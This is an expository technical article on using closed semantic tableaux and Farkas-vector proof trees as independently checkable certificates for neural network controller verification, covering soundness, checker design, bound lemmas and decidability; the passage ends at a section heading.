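# Closed semantic tableaux as checkable certificates for learned controllers

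## What a closed tableau proves

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the state of a physical system to an action. Engineers train it rather than derive it. For a car, the state might be its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead, and the action might be a brake and accelerator setting. Training can produce control policies that are hard to obtain with classical design methods, but *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) points out that these policies don't inherently guarantee how the controlled system will behave.

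Testing cannot supply the guarantee either, because each test covers one state and a controller that reads real numbers can encounter infinitely many. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verification program, begins with this limit and then turns to formal verification, which uses a computer to prove that the controller has a stated property in every state within some range.

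The specification is the stated property, for example that whenever there is an obstacle, the controller does not accelerate. Since nobody can check every state, verifiers work by refutation. They take the negated specification, "in some state there is an obstacle and the controller accelerates", and try to show that it contradicts what is known about the controller. If it does, no violating state exists and the property holds. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) formulates this problem for neural networks as deciding, for a network N and a condition P, whether there are an input x and an output y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) both hold. P is typically the negation of the desired property. The answer SAT ("satisfiable") comes with a violating input, and UNSAT means that there is none.

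Anyone can confirm a SAT result by running the network on the violating input. An UNSAT result is harder to trust because it is a single word of output from a large program, and verifiers have bugs and rounding errors like other numerical software. It doesn't give the user a proof that no counterexample exists, which a second program could check without relying on the first. The closed semantic tableau, which logicians have had for about seventy years, is such a proof.

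### The four kinds of rule

A semantic tableau is a tree of formulas that a person or program builds downwards from a list at the root. For a controller, the list holds the premises (facts about the controller) and the negated specification. A path from the root to a leaf is a branch. The formulas on a branch must all be true together, while different branches are alternatives. Fitting, in *Handbook of Tableau Methods Introduction*, describes the method in two equivalent ways. It is a refutation procedure, because it starts from the denial of the claim and breaks that denial into simpler cases. It is also a search for a model, a situation where all the root formulas are true, because each branch partly describes one.

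Evert Beth introduced the term "semantic tableau" in 1955 for a systematic attempt to construct a counterexample. Jaakko Hintikka published much the same idea that year, and Raymond Smullyan's 1968 book made the tree notation widely known. Anellis's *From semantic tableaux to Smullyan trees* traces this development. Smullyan also noticed that formulas behave in only a few ways, however many logical symbols the language has, so four kinds of rule are enough.

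| Kind of rule | Applies to | Effect on the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive (α) | X ∧ Y | adds both X and Y |
| | ¬(X ∨ Y) | adds both ¬X and ¬Y |
| | ¬(X → Y) | adds both X and ¬Y |
| Disjunctive (β) | X ∨ Y | splits it: X on one side, Y on the other |
| | X → Y | splits it: ¬X on one side, Y on the other |
| | ¬(X ∧ Y) | splits it: ¬X on one side, ¬Y on the other |
| Universal (γ) | ∀s φ(s) | adds φ(c) for any constant c |
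| | ¬∃s φ(s) | adds ¬φ(c) for any constant c |
| Existential (δ) | ∃s φ(s) | adds φ(c) for a constant c that is new to the branch |
| | ¬∀s φ(s) | adds ¬φ(c) for a constant c that is new to the branch |

A double negation ¬¬X yields X. The prover may apply the universal rule to the same formula any number of times, each time with a different constant, because what holds of every state holds of the state that the constant names.

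Only the existential rule has a condition that is easy to get wrong. Given "some state has property φ", the prover may name that state, but the name must be a constant that hasn't already been used. For example, "in some state there is an obstacle" and "in some state there is no obstacle" are both true of any ordinary road. If the prover named both states c, it would derive "there is an obstacle in c" and "there is no obstacle in c", and would appear to have shown that two true statements contradict each other. Using a new constant for the second state removes the contradiction.

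A branch closes when it contains a formula and its negation. If every branch closes, the tableau is closed. A branch without a contradiction is open, and if no rule can add anything to it, it describes a counterexample.

### A worked example

Let O(s) mean that there is an obstacle in state s, B(s) that the controller brakes in s, and A(s) that it accelerates in s. Two premises are available. For every state, if there is an obstacle the controller brakes, and for every state, if it brakes it does not accelerate. The negated specification is that in some state there is an obstacle and the controller accelerates. This is the complete tableau:

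```
 1. ∀s (O(s) → B(s))      premise
 2. ∀s (B(s) → ¬A(s))     premise
 3. ∃s (O(s) ∧ A(s))      negated specification
 4. O(c) ∧ A(c)           from 3, c is new
 5. O(c)                  from 4
 6. A(c)                  from 4
 7. O(c) → B(c)           from 1
 8. B(c) → ¬A(c)          from 2
           /                    \
 9. ¬O(c)  from 7          10. B(c)  from 7
 closed: 5 and 9              /               \
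                   11. ¬B(c)  from 8    12. ¬A(c)  from 8
                   closed: 10 and 11    closed: 6 and 12
```

Line 4 names the supposed bad state c. It is bad because there is an obstacle (line 5) and the controller accelerates (line 6). Lines 7 and 8 apply the two general premises to c, and the rest is case analysis. By line 7, either there is no obstacle in c or the controller brakes in c. The first case contradicts line 5. In the second, line 8 implies that the controller either does not brake, which contradicts line 10, or does not accelerate, which contradicts line 6. The two splits give three leaves, all closed, so the bad state cannot exist.

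The order of the steps can affect the length of the proof. If the prover had first applied the universal rule to line 1 with the constant c, then c would no longer have been new, and the bad state would have needed another name, d. The statement about c would have been true but useless, and the prover would have had to apply the rule to line 1 again, with d.

If the second premise is deleted, lines 2, 8, 11 and 12 disappear, and the branch through line 10 stays open with O(c), A(c) and B(c) on it. That branch gives a counterexample in which the controller presses both pedals at once, which the first premise does not forbid.

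The closed tableau proves only that any controller that satisfies lines 1 and 2 also satisfies the specification. For a hand-written program, somebody might be able to confirm those two lines by reading the code. For a trained network, "it brakes whenever there is an obstacle" is a claim about infinitely many inputs and may be as hard to prove as the specification. A tableau about a network therefore has to start from what is known about the network, which is its weights and the arithmetic that connects them. The example also covers only single states, not behavior over time, and a car that brakes at every obstacle can still hit one. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, makes the general point that verifying a network in isolation does not establish that the controlled system stays safe as it runs.

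### Soundness and completeness

A closed tableau proves that its root formulas cannot all be true, so if the premises hold, the negated specification is false. Call a set of formulas satisfiable if some situation makes all of them true. When a rule extends a satisfiable branch, at least one of the resulting branches is satisfiable. For the conjunctive rule, a situation that makes X ∧ Y true makes both X and Y true. For the disjunctive rule, a situation that makes X ∨ Y true makes at least one of them true, so at least one of the two new branches is satisfiable. For the universal rule, a statement true of every state is true of the state that c names. For the existential rule, if ∃s φ(s) is true, some state has the property φ, and c can be made to name that state. Because c is new to the branch, this does not change the truth value of any formula already there. So if the root formulas were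 satisfiable, every tableau grown from them would have a satisfiable branch. A closed tableau has none, because each of its branches contains a formula and its negation.

ProofWiki's *Soundness Theorem for Semantic Tableaus* runs the induction in the opposite direction, from the leaves to the root, for propositional logic, the part of logic without "every" and "some". A leaf with a contradictory pair is unsatisfiable, and a node whose children are all unsatisfiable is unsatisfiable too, so the root is unsatisfiable. Each step involves only one node and its children. A program can check a tableau the same way, except that it also has to look up earlier formulas on the branch.

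Completeness is the converse property that a closed tableau exists whenever the root formulas cannot all be true. In the propositional case, the search for one always ends. *Semantic Tableaux*, a lecture script from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, shows that expanding each formula once on each branch is enough and keeps the tree finite. It also shows that the order of expansion never changes the verdict, though it can greatly change the size of the tree. With quantifiers ("every" and "some"), a prover that eventually applies every applicable rule will still find a closed tableau if there is one. If there is none, it may run forever, because first-order logic is undecidable.

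Someone who receives a closed tableau needs only soundness: if the tableau follows the rules, the claim it proves is true. Completeness, the guarantee that every true claim has a closed tableau, matters only to the builder of a prover.

### Certificate, checker and trusted base

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) presents a general account of programs that output evidence with their answers. Its introductory example is deciding whether a graph's vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. A program that answers yes can output the colouring, and a program that answers no can output a cycle with an odd number of edges, around which two colours cannot alternate. The user can check the cycle without knowing how the program found it, and without the theorem that every graph lacking such a colouring contains an odd cycle.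 That theorem plays the same role here as completeness does for tableaux.

A certificate is a finite object that lets a separate program confirm a claim without repeating the original search. McConnell and colleagues also call a certificate a witness. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it should.

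McConnell and colleagues require that a certificate's validity be trivial to check and that there be a simple proof that a valid certificate implies the claim. They use two bad candidates to show why both conditions are needed. The first is a complete log of the program's run. A checker can easily replay the log, but concluding that the answer is right also requires knowing that the program is right, which was the original concern. The second is to provide no certificate and have the checker decide the claim itself. The proof is then trivial, but the checker has to solve the whole problem again.

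A closed tableau records the splits that the prover made, as a log would, but each line is justified by one of four kinds of rule rather than by the fact that the prover's code produced it. The soundness of these rules takes a paragraph to prove, and the proof does not involve the prover. A prover full of bugs can therefore still output a valid tableau, and if it outputs an invalid one, the checker will find the bad line. This advantage is lost if the prover takes shortcuts that the rules do not cover. Each shortcut must then become a rule that the checker knows, with its own soundness proof, or the prover must spell it out in steps that the checker accepts.

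Checking the twelve lines of the obstacle example takes little work. The checker confirms that lines 1 to 3 are the premises and the negated specification the user intended. It also confirms that each later line follows by a rule from a line above it on the same branch, that both sides of each split are present, and that c does not occur in lines 1 to 3. At each of the three leaves, it compares two formulas. The check does not depend on why the prover split line 7 before line 8.

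Tableau provers in ordinary logic already work this way. *Zenon* presents a first-order tableau prover that outputs proofs for Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. *Checking Zenon Modulo Proofs in Dedukti* (Cauderlier and Halmagrand, 2015) translates the proofs of an extended version of that prover for Dedukti, a proof checker meant to serve many provers. So a closed tableau can be a certificate, but it is still an open question whether that remains practical when the root formulas describe a neural network.

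The only gain from checking a closed tableau is that the prover no longer has to be trusted. We still have to trust the checker, the compiler and hardware it depends on, the soundness proof of every rule it accepts, and the translation of the controller and property into root formulas. If the formula for "obstacle" leaves out pedestrians, a valid tableau proves the wrong property. Isac and colleagues' checker first compares the user's query with the constraints at the root of the proof. This detects when the prover has refuted a different problem, but not when the query itself misdescribes the road.

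### What "compact" and "independently checkable" require

A certificate is compact if it is small relative to the controller. We compare it with the controller because the checker has to read the controller anyway, so a certificate a few times the size of the network's weights adds little to the checker's work. Closed tableaux may not be compact because they must contain every case. A tree that splits in two thirty times along each branch has just over a billion leaves. The twelve lines in the obstacle example don't show that tableaux are compact, since the "controller" there is two sentences long.

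One of the two parts of independent checkability is that checking should take much less time than the search took. Otherwise, the user might as well run a second prover. Among ordinary algorithms, McConnell and colleagues report that checking takes negligible time compared with computing the answer for two-colouring and maximum flow. For testing whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossings, certification multiplies the running time by a factor between 2 and 10. Checking a tableau saves time by skipping the prover's unsuccessful attempts. The prover may try many constants in the universal rule before one helps, while the checker processes only the one that helped. But where nearly all of the prover's splits end up in the finished tree, the checker must visit nearly all of them too, and can save time only on the work at each node.

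The checker must also be simpler than the prover, preferably simple enough to be proved correct. McConnell and colleagues observe that checkers are usually much simpler than the algorithms they check. Isac and colleagues say the same of their checker, which mostly walks through a tree and adds up rows of numbers, without division. Simplicity is of limited use if the two programs share code, because a fault in a common parser or arithmetic library could both cause an error in the prover and make the checker miss it.

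These demands conflict. A prover could shrink its certificate by recording only the splits and not why each leaf is contradictory. The checker would then have to find those reasons itself, which would make it slower, more complicated and more like the prover.

### Proof trees and the other kind of tableau

Builders of neural network verifiers rarely speak of semantic tableaux, and call the corresponding object a proof tree or a proof of UNSAT. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the current definition, in which each inner node is a case split that the verifier made and each leaf is a subproblem that it found to be UNSAT. In *PICID* (2025), each split separates the two phases of a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which is active when x is positive and inactive otherwise. This applies the tableau's disjunctive rule to an arithmetical disjunction. The leaves differ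 more from those of a logician's tableau, because the contradiction is between linear constraints rather than between a formula and its negation. A list of multipliers called a Farkas vector demonstrates this contradiction.

Isac and colleagues use "tableau" in an unrelated sense, for the table of linear equations that the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear constraints, rewrites as it runs. "Simplex matrix" is a safer name for this table, which has no branches and cannot close. In their proofs, the proof tree is the counterpart of the semantic tableau, and each of its nodes has its own simplex matrix.

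## How a proof about a neural network becomes a closed tableau

Isac and colleagues build their proofs directly from a network's weights and arithmetic. Their method covers networks whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs or other piecewise-linear functions. It turns a verifier's run into a proof tree with a list of constraints at the root.

### The constraints at the root

Each neuron gets two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters it and f for the value that it passes on. The weighted sums are linear equations. The link between b and f is the constraint f = ReLU(b), and the negated specification sets lower and upper limits on the inputs and outputs. The example in the paper has two inputs, two neurons in a row and one output:

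```
E1   x1 − x2 − b1 = 0       (b1 = x1 − x2)
R1   f1 = ReLU(b1)
E2   −2·f1 − b2 = 0         (b2 = −2·f1)
R2   f2 = ReLU(b2)
E3   f2 − y = 0             (y = f2)

input range                 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3,  −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
negated specification       0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5
ReLU outputs                f1 ≥ 0,  f2 ≥ 0
```

The specification is that no input in this range gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. The input x1 = 2, x2 = 1 complies because its output y is 0, with b1 = f1 = 1, b2 = −2 and f2 = 0.

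This tableau barely uses the rules for "every" and "some". Under the negated specification, some input in the range produces a forbidden output. One application of the existential rule names that input (x1, x2), and the equations that follow concern only that input. Because a network has finitely many ReLUs, a sensible search always ends, whereas a search in full first-order logic may not.

The paper's version also bounds the hidden variables, for example with b1 ≤ 0.5. The input range already implies b1 ≥ 1, so this bound makes the root contradictory before any split. Without it, the linear constraints at the root are consistent, and the proof has to use the ReLUs.

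### A phase split is the disjunctive rule

A ReLU constraint is a disjunction of two linear cases:

f = ReLU(b) means (b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b ≤ 0 and f = 0).

The disjunctive rule puts the two cases on separate branches, and the conjunctive rule then adds both parts of each case. On the active branch, the equation f = b and a bound on b replace the original ReLU constraint. Two bounds replace it on the inactive branch.

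Verifiers of this type postpone splitting as long as they can. They first ignore the ReLUs and give only the linear constraints to the simplex algorithm. If these have no solution, the branch closes. If simplex finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLUs, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the verifier picks a ReLU, splits it, and runs simplex again on each side.

At the root of the example, simplex could return x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = f1 = 1, b2 = −2 and f2 = y = 0.25. This assignment satisfies every equation and limit and the first ReLU, but it violates the second ReLU because ReLU(−2) is 0, not 0.25. The verifier therefore can't close the root by linear reasoning alone.

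### Closing a leaf with a Farkas vector

A leaf of the proof tree must contain linear constraints with no common solution. These constraints are the equations A·V = 0 and the limits l ≤ V ≤ u. The column V lists the variables, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one equation, and l and u hold the lower and upper limits of each variable. If a neuron adds a constant to its weighted sum, an extra variable with both limits equal to that constant can represent it.

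Isac and colleagues prove a variant of Farkas's lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities:

> The constraints A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u have no solution exactly when some vector w satisfies wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The vector w contains one number per equation. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results gives a single equation, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, which every solution of the original equations must satisfy. If the left-hand side is negative everywhere within the limits, the original equations have no solution there. The checker needs only this direction of the lemma, which gives soundness. The converse guarantees that a suitable w exists for every contradictory leaf, so the method is also complete.

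"Negative for every V" sounds like a claim about infinitely many cases, but the checker only has to compute the worst one. The sum is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* writes the condition out in this form:

Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) over all cᵢ > 0, plus Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ) over all cᵢ < 0, is less than 0.

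Checking w therefore requires only multiplying, adding and comparing one total with 0, with no equations to solve and no choices to make. The result is exact if the checker uses exact fractions. If the sum requires a limit that a variable lacks, that variable's coefficient must be 0, because otherwise the worst case would be infinite.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states the lemma in its textbook form, for inequalities Av ≤ b. The certificate is a vector λ with no negative entries such that λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. λ has a multiplier for every inequality, including every limit on a variable. The vector w is shorter because it covers only the equations, and the checker can get the multipliers for the limits from the signs of the cᵢ.

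### Two closed trees for the same network

Suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU and then, on the active side, the second. The result is a tree with three leaves:

```
                    root: E1, E2, E3 and limits
                   /                           \
      R1 inactive                         R1 active
      b1 ≤ 0, f1 = 0                      b1 ≥ 0
      w = (−1, 0, 0)                      E4: b1 − f1 = 0
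      closed                             /               \
                             R2 inactive             R2 active
                             b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0          b2 ≥ 0
                             w = (0, 0, 1, 0)        E5: b2 − f2 = 0
                             closed                  w = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0)

closed
```

In the leftmost leaf, w multiplies E1 by −1, which gives −x1 + x2 + b1 = 0. The left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it cannot equal 0. Since x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at most 1, b1 must be at least 1, so the first ReLU cannot be inactive.

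The middle leaf uses only E3, f2 − y = 0. Since f2 is 0 and y is at least 0.25, the left-hand side is at most −0.25.

The rightmost leaf combines three equations. Isac and colleagues write out this sum row by row in their conference slides, and with every term moved to one side it becomes:

```
−2 · E1    −2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·b1
+1 · E2                           − 2·f1 − b2
−2 · E4                  − 2·b1   + 2·f1
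-----------------------------------------------
sum        −2·x1 + 2·x2                  − b2   = 0
```

The largest possible value of the left-hand side is −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2. The underlying argument is that b1 ≥ 1 implies f1 ≥ 1, which implies b2 ≤ −2, but an active second ReLU requires b2 ≥ 0.

Adding the limits to the sum with their own multipliers, as 2·(x1 − 2) ≥ 0, 2·(1 − x2) ≥ 0 and b2 ≥ 0, cancels all the variables and leaves the false inequality −2 ≥ 0. *PICID* proves that this conversion works for every w. It performs the conversion because it writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that combine logical case analysis with arithmetic, and Alethe's arithmetic rule requires a multiplier for every constraint.

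If the verifier splits the second ReLU first, two leaves are enough:

```
                 root: E1, E2, E3 and limits
                /                           \
      R2 inactive                      R2 active
      b2 ≤ 0, f2 = 0                   b2 ≥ 0
      w = (0, 0, 1)                    E5: b2 − f2 = 0
      closed                           w = (0, 1, 1, 1)

closed
```

The left leaf closes like the middle leaf of the first tree. On the right, w adds up E2, E3 and E5:

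(−2·f1 − b2) + (f2 − y) + (b2 − f2) = −2·f1 − y.

Since f1 ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.25, this is at most −0.25. The bound depends on f1 ≥ 0, which the prover can use without splitting the first ReLU because it holds in both phases.

The smaller tree also proves a stronger result. Both of its vectors have a 0 in the place for E1, so neither contradiction depends on x1 or x2. Therefore, no input, inside or outside the stated range, gives an output between 0.25 and 0.5. (The network outputs 0 for every input.) The three-leaf tree does not show this because its leftmost leaf uses the input range.

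A verifier that starts with the wrong ReLU can still recover. The rightmost leaf of the first tree also has the Farkas vector (0, 1, 1, 0, 1), whose sum is again −2·f1 − y. This vector doesn't use E4, so the contradiction doesn't depend on the phase of the first ReLU. *PICID* looks for such independence automatically. It traces each limit in the sum back to its origin and notes which ones came from phase decisions. Those decisions cannot all hold together, and PICID records this as a new constraint, called a conflict clause, for the rest of the search. The vector (0, 1, 1, 0, 1) would give the clause "the second ReLU is not active", while (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) would give the weaker clause "the two ReLUs are not both active".

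### Where the vectors come from

The verifier gets w from its Simplex run, without a separate search. Simplex derives new equations by adding multiples of equations to other equations, so each derived equation is a combination of the original ones. Isac and colleagues have the verifier record the multipliers. When a derived equation shows that some variable cannot stay within its bounds, the multipliers for that equation are the Farkas vector w.

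The bookkeeping is harder when the verifier tightens limits as it goes, since a new limit may depend on a long chain of earlier ones. Storing the whole chain would waste memory, as much of it might never contribute to a contradiction. The verifier instead stores two vectors for each variable, one justifying its current lower limit and the other its current upper limit. Both refer directly to the original equations and to the limits in force at that node. Each time the verifier tightens a limit, it combines the vectors of the limits it used and overwrites the old vector.

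For the rightmost leaf of the first tree, the chain is short:

| New limit | Equation used | Vector that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| b1 ≥ 1 | E1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| f1 ≥ 1 | E4 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| b2 ≤ −2 | E2 | (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The last limit contradicts the lower limit b2 ≥ 0, which comes directly from the phase split, so its vector is zero. Subtracting the lower limit's vector from the upper limit's vector gives w. For n variables and m equations, this method needs 2n vectors of length m, however many times the verifier tightens a limit.

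Vectors in these trees have three, four or five entries because an active phase adds an equation. The encoding in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* avoids this by adding a variable for each ReLU, a = f − b, which is never negative. The active phase is then b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive phase is b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0. A split changes only the limits on variables, so the matrix A is the same at every node and all vectors have equal length.

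### Bound lemmas

The example has a third proof, which uses no split. E2 and f1 ≥ 0 together imply b2 ≤ 0. A ReLU whose input is never positive always outputs 0, so f2 ≤ 0. Then E3 closes the root, because f2 − y is at most −0.25.

The first step, b2 ≤ 0, is linear, and the vector (0, 1, 0) justifies it. The second step, f2 ≤ 0, depends on the shape of the ReLU function, so the proof format needs a separate rule for it. No Farkas vector can prove this step, because simplex could return an assignment with b2 = −2 and f2 = 0.25 that satisfies every linear constraint at the root.

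Isac and colleagues store such a step as a bound lemma. It consists of the limit that triggers it, a Farkas vector that proves this limit, the name of the ReLU rule, and the new limit. The checker must know the permitted rules in advance. There are five for f = ReLU(b):

| If the verifier has shown | it may conclude | because |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ p, with p > 0 | b ≥ p | a positive output equals the input |
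| b ≥ p, with p > 0 | f ≥ p | a positive input passes through unchanged |
| f ≤ q | b ≤ q | the input never exceeds the output |
| b ≤ q, with q ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | the ReLU is inactive or its input is 0 |
| b ≤ q, with q > 0 | f ≤ q | the output is either 0 or the input |

Some of these steps become linear if the encoding includes the variable a = f − b ≥ 0. The second and third rules then follow from the equation and the bound on a, so a Farkas vector could replace them. The first, fourth and fifth rules cannot be derived this way, because a ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0 still allow f to exceed the ReLU's true output.

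Each rule abbreviates a phase split in which both sides are easy. A prover that derived f2 ≤ 0 from b2 ≤ 0 by splitting would get f2 = 0 on the inactive side and f2 = b2 ≤ 0 on the active side. Since f2 ≤ 0 on both sides, the bound also holds at the node above the split. Gokavarapu generalizes this pattern into a rule called Merge, which derives a constraint on a parent node from certified bounds on its children. The paper supports the rule's soundness but doesn't test its usefulness, because it outlines experiments without reporting results.

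A lemma holds at the node where the verifier derived it and at every node below. The order of lemmas matters because two lemmas could otherwise be used to prove each other. For any ReLU, the third rule derives b ≤ 0 from f ≤ 0, and the fourth derives f ≤ 0 from b ≤ 0. A checker that allowed this circular reasoning would accept that every ReLU is permanently off. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* numbers the lemmas in the order of their discovery and lets each depend only on earlier ones.

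Verifiers derive lemmas before knowing whether the proof will need them, and many go unused. The coefficients cᵢ show which limits a Farkas vector uses, so a program can start at the leaves, trace those limits back to the lemmas that produced them, and delete all other lemmas. In the worked example in *PICID*, the verifier derives one lemma at the root, but neither leaf uses it, so the program would remove it.

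The three certificates for the toy network compare as follows:

| Strategy | Phase splits | Leaves | Bound lemmas | Farkas vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split R1, then R2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Split R2 first | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Lemma about R2 at the root | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The lemma removes the last split but doesn't reduce the number of vectors to check, because it requires its own vector. The lemma helps more when many branches below the node reuse it.

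### The checking algorithm

The checker walks through the tree from the root and keeps the current equations and limits up to date. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, describe the traversal in most detail. Together with the initial comparison that Isac and colleagues require, it amounts to this:

```
CHECK(query, proof)
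  if the root's equations, limits and ReLUs do not match the query: reject
  VISIT(root, A, l, u)
  accept if nothing was rejected

VISIT(node, A, l, u)
  for each lemma at the node, in order:
      compute the limit that its Farkas vector proves from A, l and u
      if no permitted ReLU rule leads from this limit to the lemma: reject
      tighten l or u by the lemma
  if the node is a leaf:
      c = wᵀ·A
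      total = sum of c_i·u_i for positive c_i and c_i·l_i for negative c_i
      if total ≥ 0: reject
  otherwise:
      if the children are not the two phases of one ReLU in the query: reject
      for each child:
          VISIT(child, A with the phase's equation added if it has one,
                       l and u tightened by the phase's limits)
```

The test on the children is as important as the arithmetic. If a faulty prover replaced the active child in the two-leaf tree with a second copy of the inactive child, both leaves would still pass the Farkas test. A checker that tested only the leaves would then accept a proof that does not cover the active phase.

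Desmartin and colleagues' program represents proofs with two data types that rule out some malformed proofs. One is for inner nodes, which hold a list of children, and the other is for leaves, which hold a contradiction vector. A branch that ends without a vector fits neither type. The same group later proved parts of such a checker correct, including its use of the Farkas lemma.

Lemma vectors go through almost the same test as leaf vectors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* that proving a tighter limit is equivalent to refuting its negation. To prove b2 ≤ 0, one can assume b2 > 0 and derive a contradiction from E2 and f1 ≥ 0. Each lemma is therefore a small refutation followed by one ReLU rule.

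The algorithm checks only whether a proof is valid, so it can accept one with unnecessary steps. In the 2023 paper's example, the network's output y equals f3, and the negated specification includes y ≥ 2. A lemma at the root establishes f3 ≤ 1, which already contradicts y ≥ 2, but the tree still splits the third ReLU and closes two leaves. The algorithm accepts the proof with this extra split.

A leaf can fail the check because rounding made its Farkas vector wrong, even though the leaf's constraints are contradictory. Isac and colleagues propose passing only that leaf to a slower solver that uses exact arithmetic. If this solver produces a proof, that proof can replace the faulty one without any change to the rest of the tree.

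### How close this is to a textbook tableau

The proof tree matches a tableau exactly from the root down to the leaves. The premises and phase splits follow the textbook rules, and formulas on a branch remain available further down. Verifiers replace old limits only with tighter ones, so a Farkas vector that justified a limit at a parent node still justifies that limit, or a tighter one, at the children.

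An open branch can provide a counterexample. If the negated specification is changed to 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, the branch with the first ReLU active and the second inactive no longer closes, because its linear constraints have the solution x1 = 2, x2 = 1, b1 = f1 = 1, b2 = −2, f2 = y = 0. This solution is a real run of the network that violates the specification.

The leaves of the proof match those of an ordinary tableau less closely. An ordinary branch closes when it contains a formula and its negation, which a checker can detect by comparing symbols. A Farkas vector may combine hundreds of equations and limits, no two of which contradict each other, so the checker also needs to multiply equations by numbers and add them. Logicians call this theory reasoning, because the branch closes relative to a theory, in this case linear arithmetic. It adds one rule to the trusted base, and the rule has a short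 soundness proof based on the fact that a sum cannot be both 0 and negative.

Bound lemmas don't match any of the four kinds of textbook rule, which always split a disjunction before drawing a conclusion from it. But every lemma abbreviates a split, so a program could expand a proof tree with lemmas into one without them that has more branches. Lemmas therefore affect the size of proofs but not which claims can be proved.

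Textbook branches and ReLU branches also differ in how much they overlap. After a textbook split into X and Y, both may be true, so the prover may examine the same situation twice. The two phases of a ReLU overlap only at b = 0, where both give f = 0. Gokavarapu requires the children of a split to be disjoint, and some verifiers achieve something similar by splitting the input range instead of a ReLU. Disjoint cases save work, but soundness only requires that the cases together cover every possibility.

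*PICID* departs furthest from the textbook tableau, since its finished proof is a list of steps rather than a tree. In its example, the leaf for the inactive phase yields b1 ≥ 0, the leaf for the active phase yields "not b1 ≥ 0", and a final step combines the two into a contradiction. The same kind of clashing pair of literals closes a textbook branch, but here it comes at the end of the proof, after the arithmetic has eliminated both phases.

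### Encoding the network in Łukasiewicz logic

A more literal approach would translate the network itself into logical formulas. Łukasiewicz logic is a natural candidate because its formulas can take any truth value from 0 to 1. Negation turns a value v into 1 − v, and the disjunction φ ⊕ ψ adds the values of φ and ψ and caps the sum at 1. By McNaughton's theorem, the formulas of this logic represent exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions from [0, 1]ⁿ to [0, 1] whose pieces have integer coefficients.

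Trained networks rarely have integer weights. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*, get around the restriction to integers by pairing each formula with side conditions. For example, no formula can express the constant 1/3, but a variable Z can stand for it if Z must have the same truth value as ¬(Z ⊕ Z). This condition forces Z = 1 − 2Z, so Z = 1/3. The ReLU itself is another obstacle. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) proves that no Łukasiewicz formula is equivalent to ReLU(x) under the scaling it uses to turn numbers into truth values.

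They build one such pair for each neuron and connect the pairs through shared variables. The encoding grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Their earlier method, in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025), first divided the input space into regions with one linear function each, and took time exponential in the number of neurons. The new encoding applies to ReLU networks with inputs between 0 and 1 whose outputs are cut off at 0 and 1.

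Preto and Finger suggest formal verification as a use for the encoding. A tableau built on it would consist of logical formulas from the root down, but it would still need arithmetic to close. To break up φ ⊕ ψ, a prover has to split on whether the two truth values add up to less than 1. If they do, the result is their sum, and otherwise it is 1. This is a phase split, and each branch again ends in linear constraints on real numbers. A Farkas vector would be the obvious way to show that these constraints contradict each other.

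## Theorems on which properties can be decided

A search that only splits ReLUs always ends, but a search in full first-order logic may not. Whether a user can count on an answer therefore depends on the kind of property. A class of questions is decidable if some program halts with the correct answer to every question in the class. Mathematicians have settled whether most of the kinds of property that arise in control are decidable.

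### Valid sentences and the limits of search

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that first-order validity is undecidable, which means that no program can take an arbitrary first-order sentence and always report correctly whether it is valid. A sentence is valid if it is true in every structure, that is, for every collection of objects and every interpretation of the symbols. For example, "If the two premises about obstacles hold, so does the specification" is valid because it is true whatever O, B and A mean.

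This result is compatible with completeness, which guarantees that every valid sentence has a closed tableau with the sentence's negation at the root. A sentence that is not valid has no such tableau, and no procedure can detect this in every case. First-order validity is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every valid sentence but may run forever on one that is not valid.

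The theorem also rules out any general limit on the size of certificates. Suppose that a computable function f gave such a limit, so that every valid sentence of length n had a closed tableau with at most f(n) symbols. This program would then decide validity:

1. Compute f(n) for the given sentence.
2. Write down every tableau for the sentence with at most f(n) symbols. Apart from the names of constants, there are finitely many.
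3. Check each one. If one of them is closed, answer "valid", and otherwise answer "not valid".

The program would always halt with the right answer, which Church and Turing proved impossible, so f cannot exist. For any computable function, even one that grows much faster than 2ⁿ, some valid sentence has a smallest closed tableau that exceeds the bound. Each function has infinitely many such sentences, because a finite list of exceptions could be built into f. The argument doesn't identify these sentences or show that they are common, and the tableau for the obstacle example needed only twelve lines.

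### A tableau that runs forever

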